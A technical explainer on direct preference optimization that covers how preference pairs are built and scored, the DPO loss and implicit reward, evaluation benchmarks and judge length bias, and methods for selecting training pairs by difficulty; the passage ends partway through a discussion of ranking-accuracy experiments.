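# Selecting preference pairs by how difficult they are for the model being trained

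## How direct preference optimization learns from a pair of responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label for which is better, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the stored comparisons.

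Machines can now produce such comparisons cheaply, so public datasets hold tens of thousands of them, and developers have to choose which to train on. One approach is to sort the pairs by how difficult they are for the model being trained. The possible meanings of "difficult" depend on where the pairs come from and what DPO computes for each one.

### Where the pairs come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). In the original method, the developer samples two responses from the model and a human rater picks one. If several raters vote, the majority decides. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most datasets either rely on a single rater or publish only the aggregate label. In the published data, a pair that split the raters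 evenly then looks the same as a unanimous one.

Another language model can do the labelling. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a widely used open dataset, this way. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, picked four models at random to answer it from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

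That procedure yields scores, but DPO needs pairs. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) converted the scores into pairs to train the chat model Zephyr-7B. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen response and one of the other three as the rejected response. They picked the rejected response at random, instead of always using the worst answer, because they wanted more variety and a harder task. The resulting dataset, UltraFeedback-binarized, has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

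In pairs made this way, the gap in quality between the two responses varies. One pair may contain a careful GPT-4 answer and a muddled one from a small model, while another contains two good answers whose scores differ by a quarter of a point. People also often disagree with GPT-4 about which response is better. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, since ties counted as a third answer. The students agreed with one another slightly less often than they agreed with GPT-4, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions themselves rather than from GPT-4.

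Some labels are plainly faulty. Argilla, a maker of data-annotation software, found chosen responses that had the top overall score of 10 but a highly negative written critique, and traced the fault to about 2,000 examples. Binarizing the scores also loses information, which no bug fix can restore. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 analysis, notes that the binarized version reduces four separate scores to one label, which has to favour either helpfulness or safety when the two conflict.

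### The policy and the reference model

Developers normally apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning, because a pretrained language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model prompts with good responses and raise the probability it assigns to those responses. Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues before applying DPO. When they skipped fine-tuning and applied DPO to the base model, it learned nothing from the pairs and performed very poorly.

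DPO then starts with two copies of the fine-tuned model. Training changes the weights of one copy, the policy π. The other copy, the reference model π_ref, stays frozen and is used to measure how much the policy has changed. Each copy assigns a probability to a response y given a prompt x by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words).

### From a reward to a loss

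Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the same objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback pursues: make the expected reward r(x, y) as large as possible, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A positive constant, beta (β), sets the size of the penalty. The policy that solves this problem exactly has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy scales the reference model's probability for each response up or down according to the reward. The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The larger β is, the weaker the scaling and the closer the policy stays to the reference model.

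The next move is to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so calculating it would take far too much computation, but training does not require it. The derivation assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

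What remains of the reward is the part that the two models can supply between them. This is the implicit reward of a response:

r̂(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

It is positive if the policy now gives the response more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less. Subtracting the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's gives the implicit margin:

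m = r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)

Under the Bradley–Terry model the policy's implied probability that the chosen response is the better one equals σ(m), where σ is the logistic function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The DPO loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(m) = log( 1 + e^(−m) )

Written out in full, with the average taken over all pairs in the dataset, this is the formula in the original paper:

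L_DPO = −average of log σ( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen response is under the model being trained than under the reference model. The second does the same for the rejected response, and the margin is the difference between the two multiplied by β.

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both implicit rewards are zero and m = 0. Then σ(m) is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, for every pair in the dataset, however easy or hard a person would find the choice. If training raises a pair's margin to m = 2, its loss falls to about 0.127. If m instead falls to −2, the loss rises to about 2.127. Each update pushes up the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the push is stronger when the margin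 is lower.

With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to grow by a factor of e^20, or roughly 485 million. Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, small changes in each token's probability can produce this growth. UltraFeedback's responses average about 305 tokens, and at that length it is enough to raise each token's probability by about 3% in the chosen response and lower it by about 3% in the rejected one.

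The margin depends only on a difference, so the loss can fall while both responses become less probable, provided that the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The margin also measures change since the start of training, not the policy's present preference. For example, if the reference model gives the rejected response a thousand times the probability of the chosen one, and training cuts that to a hundred times, the margin is positive and the loss is below 0.693, but the policy is still far more likely to produce the rejected response. Chen and colleagues stress this distinction because users receive text sampled from the policy.

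A cutoff such as "margin below 0.1" means little unless the reader knows β, because the margin is scaled by β. Tunstall and colleagues set β to 0.1, while Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) set it to 0.01 in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. If a policy has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, its margin is 0.139 under the first setting and 0.0139 under the second. In practice the gap between two training runs need not be tenfold, since a smaller β also allows the policy to move further from the reference model.

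### How researchers measure the result

One selection of pairs is better than another if training on it produces a better model. Studies of pair selection mostly measure this with a few automatic benchmarks, three of which use another language model as a judge.

AlpacaEval 2 gives the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of answers, and the win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer. The baseline dates from November 2023, so win rates are of little use for comparing a system with today's best models, but they can still separate two training runs of the same small model. Earlier results need careful interpretation because the first AlpacaEval used a much weaker baseline, text-davinci-003. The 90.6% that Tunstall and colleagues report for Zephyr-7B is a win rate against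 that older baseline.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. GPT-4 usually grades each answer from 1 to 10. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more demanding benchmark, Arena-Hard, by filtering 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, down to 500 difficult ones. A judge compares the tested model's answers with those of a strong baseline, seeing each pair in both orders. The paper also measured how often each benchmark could distinguish two leading models, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard distinguished 87.4% of model pairs and MT-Bench 22.6%. Arena-Hard's own developers made this comparison,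 but a gap that wide is good reason to distrust small differences on MT-Bench.

RewardBench instead tests whether a model can recognise the better of two responses. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a verified chosen and rejected response. The benchmark measures how often a model scores the chosen response higher, and guessing gives 50%. For a DPO-trained model, the score for each response is its implicit reward. A high RewardBench result does not guarantee good answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, a better RewardBench score went with worse results after training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder successor in *RewardBench 2* and report that models score about 20 points lower on it.

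Judges can also mistake length for quality. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a rephrased copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the same model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

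The length-controlled win rate corrects for differences in answer length. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from which model answered, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. The corrected win rate is the one the regression predicts when the length difference is set to zero. With this correction, the same experiment moved the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the ranking of models came closer to the ranking by human voters on Chatbot Arena.

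The bias varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five more recent judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini 2.5 models favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. Claude's margin was a net six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence of a bias towards shorter answers. Still, the results suggest that a raw win rate depends on which model is judging.

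Chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones, so a pair-selection rule that happens to keep pairs with long chosen responses may train a wordier model, whose raw win rate will rise even if its answers are no better. Where a study reports both raw and length-controlled win rates, the length-controlled one deserves more weight.

### Which pairs to keep

Some evidence suggests that more pairs are not always better. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) graded the pairs in five public DPO datasets for quality, difficulty and reward, and drew a smaller mixture from them. The mixture was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, one of the five datasets, but produced better benchmark results. These grades do not depend on which model is later trained on the data.

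The alternative is to judge each pair using the model being trained, through its implicit reward, its ranking of the two responses or its loss. When there are more pairs than are useful, one could keep those that are easy for the model, those that are hard or those in between, and published methods recommend opposite choices. Gao and colleagues discard the pairs with the highest loss, while other methods select pairs whose responses the model barely separates or ranks in the wrong order. The experiments have mostly used open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters.

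## Measuring how hard a pair is for a given model

A pair can be easy by one measure and hard by another, so a rule such as "discard the hard pairs" selects different data depending on how the developer measures hardness. Researchers have used the probabilities of the two responses, the same probabilities averaged per token, the implicit margin, the DPO loss on pairs kept out of training, the training step by which a model has learned a pair, and the difference between two scores from an outside judge.

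### One pair, several measures

In an invented example, the chosen response has 60 tokens, the rejected response has 50, and β is 0.1. The probability of a whole response is tiny, so it is easier to work with its natural logarithm, which is negative and closer to zero for more probable responses. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. After some training, the policy gives the chosen response −118 and the rejected one −114.

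The simplest test is whether the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This pair fails, because the gap of 4 means that the policy is e^4, or about 55, times more likely to produce the rejected response. Before training, it was e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely. Training has moved the pair a long way in the right direction, but ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that pass the test, does not reflect this because the ranking has not changed.

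Raw probability also penalizes long responses, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Length-normalized ranking divides each log-probability by the number of tokens. The policy then gives the chosen response −1.97 per token and the rejected one −2.28, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 14% and 10%. The chosen response therefore ranks first, as it already did under the reference model (−2.00 against −2.20).

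Normalizing probabilities by response length can change a model's measured ranking accuracy. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested the DPO-trained Zephyr-7B on validation data from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with human preferences. The model ranked 42% of the pairs correctly by raw probability and 54% after normalization. They warn that the normalized figure may mean little in practice, since it is unclear how to generate text from length-normalized probabilities.

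The implicit margin compares the policy with the reference model. Training raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response by 4, so their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.4. The margin is therefore 0.6, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.44. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so this pair counts as correct even though the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected response.

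The two accuracies are easy to confuse. The sample DPO code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a metric called "dpo_pair_accuracy", which compares implicit rewards and would count the example as a success.

| Measure | Before training | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen minus rejected | −10 (wrong order) | −4 (wrong order) |
| Log-probability per token, chosen and rejected | −2.00 and −2.20 (right order) | −1.97 and −2.28 (right order) |
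| Implicit margin | 0 (tie) | 0.6 (right order) |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.44 |

Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper also contains a formula for how far training must go before the raw ranking changes. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one, which is 10 in the example. The implicit margin equals β times the sum of c and the policy's own gap, chosen minus rejected. When the policy gives both responses the same probability, its gap is zero and the margin is exactly βc. The ranking is therefore correct only once the margin reaches βc, or, in terms of the loss, once

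loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

In the example, the margin has to reach 1 and the loss has to fall to 0.313. If the reference model had favoured the rejected response by 50 instead of 10, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. Chen and colleagues propose using c to find pairs that DPO will struggle to learn, which takes little compute because c requires no preference training. However, c measures how hard it is to reverse a ranking, so a pair with a large c may still acquire a positive margin quickly.

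### The external gap does not depend on the model

The external gap is the score that a separate judge or reward model gives the chosen response minus the score it gives the rejected one. Unlike the measures above, it doesn't use the probabilities that a language model assigns. If GPT-4 had rated the two responses in the example 4.5 and 3.0, the external gap would be 1.5, regardless of which model the developer trained or for how long.

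*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines "pairwise difficulty" as the difference between the two ratings stored in the dataset, with a smaller difference meaning a harder pair. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a measure of the quality of response pairs, calculates a similar gap from a reward model's scores, not from the policy, and calls it a reward margin.

A small external gap means the judge found the two responses about equally good. The model in training may still separate them easily, perhaps because the chosen response is in a style it has already learned to favour. Conversely, a judge may score a correct calculation far above an incorrect one even though a small model cannot follow the calculations.

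The "query difficulty" in *When Data is the Algorithm* is different again because it describes only the prompt. In the datasets the paper examined, reward scores for both chosen and rejected responses tended to rise with query difficulty, so a difficult prompt does not necessarily produce two responses that are close in quality.

### Why the margin needs a trained scoring model

The implicit margin and the loss can't show which pairs are hard for a particular model before training starts, which is when a developer wants to select data. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0 and the same loss. Sorting UltraFeedback's 61,100 training pairs by either measure at that point would leave them all tied.

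To get margins that differ between pairs, a developer needs a scoring model, which is a model that has already had some preference training. Its margin on a pair compares its probabilities with those of the checkpoint from which its preference training began. Gao and colleagues call their scoring models "reference models", which can be confused with the frozen copy in the DPO loss.

The model that scores a pair should not have been trained on it. DPO updates on a pair tend to raise that pair's margin directly, so a low loss afterwards may show only that the model has memorized the label. A high margin on an unseen pair has to come from what the model learned from other data. In extreme cases, a model that makes many passes over the data can memorize a reversed label, which makes the faulty pair look easy. Training order also matters, because pairs from early batches have influenced the weights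 for longer than pairs from late ones.

The loss on such a pair is the held-out loss, which papers usually call validation loss. The 0.44 in the example is a held-out loss only if the policy that produced −118 and −114 was trained only on other pairs. Strictly, held-out loss measures how well the preferences in the rest of the data predict this one. If most pairs in a dataset favour plain answers over chatty ones, a pair with the opposite preference will have a high held-out loss even if its question is simple.

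Gao and colleagues also use a slower measure, the learned step. They follow a held-out pair throughout a training run and record the step after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4. A later learned step means a harder pair. Suppose a pair checked every 100 steps has margins of 0.1, 0.45, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6, and values above 0.6 after that. The margin first passes 0.4 at step 200 but drops below it at step 300, so the learned step is 300. Calculating the learned step exactly requires evaluating every pair again after each update, so the team use held-out loss for whole datasets.

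The threshold of 0.4 corresponds to an implied probability of about 60% that the chosen response is better. With β at 0.1, the example pair's margin is above this threshold. With Gao and colleagues' β of 0.01, the same change in probabilities would give a margin of only 0.06.

### Two ways to obtain a scoring model

Gao and colleagues train scoring models from the same fine-tuned model that they will later align. They split the dataset at random into two halves, train one copy of the model on each half with DPO, and use each copy to calculate the loss on the half it has not seen. They repeat this with two more random splits, which brings the total to six scoring models. Each pair then has three held-out losses, and they rank the pairs by the average.

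They set the cutoff by rank, such as the easiest 50%, because held-out losses differ in scale and distribution between models. Averaging over several scoring models reduces the influence of any one split. In their tests, using more scoring models improved length-controlled win rates, and they chose six as a compromise between win rate and compute.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, avoid this training by using a model that someone else has already aligned. Their default scoring model is LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and they calculate its margins against its checkpoint from before preference training. They then use the selected pairs to train different models, including an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO and separate reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter version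 of Gemma 2.

Gao and colleagues estimate how hard a pair is for the model they are about to train, whereas Qi and colleagues estimate how hard it is for another model and assume that the result carries over. Their procedure also doesn't ensure that the other model wasn't trained on the pairs it scores. Popular datasets appear in many training mixtures, so some pairs may lack the small margins that Qi and colleagues look for only because the scoring model had already seen them.

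If the same model does the scoring, the two methods put pairs in the same order, because the loss falls as the margin rises. Qi and colleagues rank by the signed margin, not its distance from zero, so a pair at −2 counts as harder than a pair at 0.

A "hard" pair can therefore be either small-margin or misranked. A small-margin pair has a margin near zero, so the scoring model gives each response about an even chance of being the better one. A misranked pair has a negative margin, which means the model scores the rejected response higher. At a margin of −2, for instance, the implied probability that the label is right is only 12%. Gao and colleagues obtained better models by discarding high-loss pairs, while Qi and colleagues obtained good models by training only on such pairs.

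### Whether difficulty belongs to the pair or to the model

The evidence suggests that difficulty depends partly on the pair and partly on the model being trained. Scores computed with one model are therefore somewhat useful for training another, but they can't fully replace scores computed with the model being trained.

Gao and colleagues tested this by measuring the learned steps of 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback-binarized in 40 training runs. They trained four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of the data each. The models learned some pairs within a few steps and others only after more than 900, near the end of training, and the order was similar across runs and models. A pair's difficulty therefore does not depend much on the random seed or on the other pairs in the training set.

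In the same experiment, the team checked whether held-out loss could replace the learned step. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between a pair's average learned step and its average held-out loss was between 0.92 and 0.93 for each of the four models. This is good evidence that held-out loss, which is faster to compute, can replace the learned step. It is weaker evidence that either measure captures difficulty in some deeper sense, because both derive from the same implicit margin. The learned step is when the margin passes a threshold, and held-out loss reflects how large the margin is after training.

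How hard a pair is depends somewhat on model size. Gao and colleagues compared models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and classed 63.7% of the pairs as easy for the 3B model and 81.3% as easy for the 14B model. Most pairs that were easy for a smaller model were also easy for a larger one. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because a random 81.3% of the dataset would contain about four-fifths of the 3B model's easy pairs.

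A more direct test was to train a 7B model on pairs sorted from easy to hard, once using its own scoring models and once using 3B ones. The 3B ordering helped moderately, though slightly less than the 7B model's own, so scores from a smaller related model are usable.

Qi and colleagues found even less dependence on the scoring model. They scored Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, with three families of models, and each time trained a reward model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. Accuracy on RewardBench was 0.759 with the Llama 3 scorer, 0.750 with Tulu 3 and 0.749 with Gemma 2. A random 10% gave 0.719, so switching scorers changed accuracy much less than replacing random selection with any of the three.

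The reward models in the test started from gemma-2-2b-it, which was also the Gemma 2 scoring model. If difficulty were mostly specific to the model being trained, the pairs selected with this scorer should have been the most useful. They came last, though the gap was too small to mean much. The comparison is imperfect because the Gemma margins are measured from the pretrained base model, so they reflect supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

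Qi and colleagues conclude that pairs difficult for one model are generally difficult for all. This does not follow from their scores, because two quite different subsets can train equally good reward models. Gao and colleagues' learned steps support the claim more directly, though their test on a 3B model shows its limits.

It is less clear whether the external gap could replace a scoring model. Pang and colleagues compared UltraFeedback's ratings with the held-out losses that Gao and colleagues had released for three models. They report a clear correlation but give no coefficient in the text. They call the correlation positive, although it should be negative if the two measures agree, because wide gaps would then go with low losses. They probably mean that the measures agree about which pairs are hard, since they conclude that the ratings are good enough to replace the loss.

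Gao and colleagues examined the same relationship and were more sceptical. They sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by held-out loss and compared the GPT-4 and reward-model gaps in each. Difficult pairs tended to have more negative gaps under the reward model, but the distributions for the three groups overlapped heavily. Both findings can be true, since a correlation that is visible on a plot of tens of thousands of pairs can still be of little use for predicting the difficulty of any single pair. Ratings may help a developer sort a dataset roughly, but not identify which pairs will be hard for a particular model.

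### Response length as a confound

Small shifts in token probabilities add up over a long response, so pairs with long responses can reach larger margins in either direction than pairs with short ones. Selecting pairs by margin might therefore partly select them by length.

A length-normalized margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards after each is divided by the number of tokens in its response. Normalizing can change whether a pair counts as correctly ranked. If a chosen response of 300 tokens has an implicit reward of 0.6 and a rejected response of 100 tokens has 0.4, the raw margin is 0.2 and the pair counts as correctly ranked. Per token, the rewards are 0.002 and 0.004, so the pair counts as misranked.

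Qi and colleagues tried both versions on Skywork, again training reward models on the selected 10% of pairs. They also trained one on the longest 10% of pairs, regardless of margin.

| How the 10% was selected | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smallest raw margins | 0.759 |
| Smallest length-normalized margins | 0.742 |
| Longest pairs | 0.730 |
| At random | 0.719 |

Selecting pairs by raw margin improved on random selection. Selecting the longest pairs gave a little over a quarter of that improvement, and selecting by normalized margin gave somewhat more than half. Length seems to explain some of the benefit, but margins also carry other information. The comparison covers one dataset and one kind of trained model, and the differences are small enough that repeated runs would be useful.

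The pairs with small raw margins were also about 7% longer than average. Their chosen responses averaged 2,198 tokens, against 2,057 in the full dataset, and their rejected responses averaged 2,506, against 2,337. Qi and colleagues suggest that longer responses contain more to learn from. If so, length is a legitimate part of what the margin measures, and normalizing it away would do harm.

Other measures of difficulty also correlate with response length. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs their formula marks as hard to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones. Gao and colleagues found that pairs with high held-out loss tended to have longer responses, though their lengths overlapped considerably with those of lower-loss pairs. A comparison between easy and hard data is therefore partly a comparison between short and long data unless the experiment controls for length.

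### The cost of scoring

With a ready-made scoring model, each pair needs four forward passes, because each of the two responses goes through both the aligned model and its earlier checkpoint. A forward pass computes a text's probabilities without updating any weights, so it takes much less compute than a training step. On Skywork, Qi and colleagues took 83 minutes to score the pairs, select a tenth of them and train on that tenth with DPO, compared with 126 minutes to train on all the pairs.

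Cutting the data by 90% saved only a third of the time because the pairs also had to be scored. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training on the selected tenth took about 13 of the 83 minutes, and scoring took most of the other 70. A developer who stores the margins and reuses them for several models would save more time. The 83 minutes exclude the preference training of the borrowed model, which its original developers had already done.

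The method of Gao and colleagues requires six extra training runs before the final model's training begins. Each run covers half the data, so together they amount to three passes over the full dataset. Selecting pairs this way cannot save computation when training a single model, so it is only justified if the resulting model is better.

Published timings understate how long it takes to calculate held-out losses. Pang and colleagues report 20 minutes for UltraFeedback on eight H100 processors, and about 40 minutes for training on the full dataset with the same hardware. At that speed, the six training runs on half the dataset would alone take two hours, so the 20 minutes presumably cover only scoring the pairs with models that are already trained. They report zero minutes for their own measure, the external gap, because UltraFeedback comes with GPT-4's ratings.

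## Whether pairs the model already ranks correctly teach it little

Once every pair has a score, the developer still has to decide which pairs to keep. One popular answer is to drop those the model already gets right, on the grounds that training on them barely changes it. Qi and colleagues' practice of keeping only the pairs with the smallest margins fits this view. The argument runs as follows:

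1. A factor of σ(−m), where m is the pair's implicit margin, scales the gradient that the pair contributes.
2. The factor shrinks as the margin grows.
3. A pair with a small gradient teaches the model little.
4. Developers can therefore discard the pairs that the model ranks correctly.

The statements about the factor follow from calculus. It is much less certain that a small factor means little learning, and whether correctly ranked pairs teach the model little depends on what "ranks correctly" means.

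### The factor that scales each gradient

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The DPO loss on a pair is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its derivative with respect to the margin is −1/(1 + e^m), which equals −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through the policy's two log-probabilities. Applying the chain rule gives the update for one pair, before the learning rate:

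update = β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) )

The term in brackets is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) equals 1 − σ(m), which is the probability that the label is wrong according to the policy's implicit rewards.

| Implicit margin | Loss | Factor σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
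| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the same factor and points out that every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half. Because the factor cannot exceed 1, a badly misranked pair gets at most twice its starting weight, whereas a pair with a margin of 4 gets about a twenty-eighth of its starting weight.

DPO therefore already gives easy pairs little weight. If their gradients are negligible, discarding them saves computing time but should barely change the trained model. When a study reports that a model improved after its developers dropped easy pairs, their small weight alone cannot explain the improvement.

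### How soon the factor shrinks

With a small β, the model has to change a great deal to reach a margin of 2. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B for one epoch (a single pass over the data) with β at 0.01. The log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities then has to grow by 200 to produce a margin of 2, compared with 20 when β is 0.1. For two responses of 305 tokens, UltraFeedback's average, this means raising the probability of every chosen token by about 39% and lowering that of every rejected token by about 28%. A token's probability cannot rise that much if it is already above 72%. Training may well end before many pairs reach a margin of 2.

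A pair can keep most of its weight even after it counts as learned. Gao and colleagues, who also set β to 0.01, treat a pair as learned once its margin stays above 0.4. At that margin, its weight is 0.40, four-fifths of its starting value.

Some pairs reach the flat part of the curve. Chen and colleagues list training pairs that were easy for Pythia 2.8B, an open model from 2023. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, two of these pairs had average losses of 0.16 and 0.052. Since the factor equals 1 − e^(−loss), their factors were about 0.15 and 0.05. Both were extreme cases, in which the reference model already favoured the chosen response by more than 500 in log-probability.

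The factor is also only one part of the gradient. It multiplies the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients, and the size of that difference varies from pair to pair. If two responses open with the same 200 tokens, the contributions of those tokens cancel exactly, and only the rest of each response affects the update. A pair of near-copies with a factor of 0.5 can therefore produce a smaller update than two unrelated answers with a factor of 0.12. Longer responses tend to have larger gradients because they sum contributions from more tokens.

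The effect of a small factor on a pair's gradient also depends on the optimizer. Chen and colleagues used RMSProp for DPO, and many other developers use AdamW. Both divide each update by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. If the factor falls for all pairs together, the optimizer largely compensates and the steps stay about the same size. A small factor therefore reduces a pair's influence mainly when other pairs still have large factors.

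### Two ways of being correct

A model can rank a pair correctly by probability, by implicit reward or by both, but only the implicit reward affects the factor. Before training, every pair has a margin of zero and a factor of 0.5, so discarding a pair because the reference model already ranks it correctly by probability would remove one with as much weight as any other. For example, Pythia ranked the two easy pairs from its training data correctly from the outset, yet DPO still drove their losses far below the starting value of 0.693.

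Conversely, the factor can be small for a pair the policy still ranks wrongly. The worked pair from the previous section has a margin of 0.6, so its factor has dropped to 0.35, although the policy is still about 55 times more likely to write the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". In their example, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 in log-probability, and after some training the policy still favours it by 1. With β at 1, the margin is 2 and the factor is 0.12.

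How much the gradient fades depends heavily on β. With the same probabilities and the more usual β of 0.1, the margin would be 0.2 and the factor 0.45, so the gradient would hardly fade. Premature satisfaction becomes serious only when the reference model's error is large compared with 1/β.

However, the reference model often misranks pairs. Yuan and colleagues calculated the log-probability gap on UltraFeedback's training pairs for three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, a fine-tuned one and a preference-trained one. The stronger versions made fewer mistakes, but even the preference-trained model favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

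Their remedy, HyPO, changes DPO only for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. For these, it replaces the reference model's gap with zero, so the factor depends on the policy's own ranking. The worked pair would start with a factor of 0.73 instead of DPO's 0.50, and after the training described it would still have 0.60 instead of 0.35. Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO scored on average a relative 41.2% higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. This supports keeping the weight high on pairs whose raw ranking is still wrong. The extra weight also tends to go to pairs with long chosen responses, because length lowers raw probability, so HyPO may encourage longer answers.

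*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the answer that the reference model would produce by always taking the most probable next token. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

### How rarely DPO reverses a ranking

Much of the interest in misranked pairs goes back to Chen and colleagues' 2024 experiments. They measured ranking accuracy in open models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B, and found that most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Two sets of models allow a comparison before and after DPO:

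| Test data | Zephyr 7B, before and after DPO | Tulu 2 7B, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (chatbot replies) | 46.2% → 46.5% | 46.7% → 46.1% |
| AlpacaFarm (instructions) | 41.5% → 42.1% | 41.9% → 42.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit posts) | 23.5% → 23.4% | 23.4% → 23.4% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 78.9% → 79.6% | 77.8% → 77.7% |

DPO left all of these figures almost unchanged. Zephyr's DPO data came from UltraFeedback, so its figures in the table show how little the training carried over to other datasets, not how well the model fitted its own training data. The last row is an exception to the 60% rule, and normalizing for length raises Zephyr's score there to 95.1%. On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues counted a ranking as correct only if the model put all four answers to a prompt in the right order. Zephyr did this 1.8% of the time, but that is weak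 evidence of how well it ranks pairs, since random ordering would succeed only 4.2% of the time.

To see what happens during training, they used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, with three random seeds for each model. They tracked 1,000 of the training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the current policy did.

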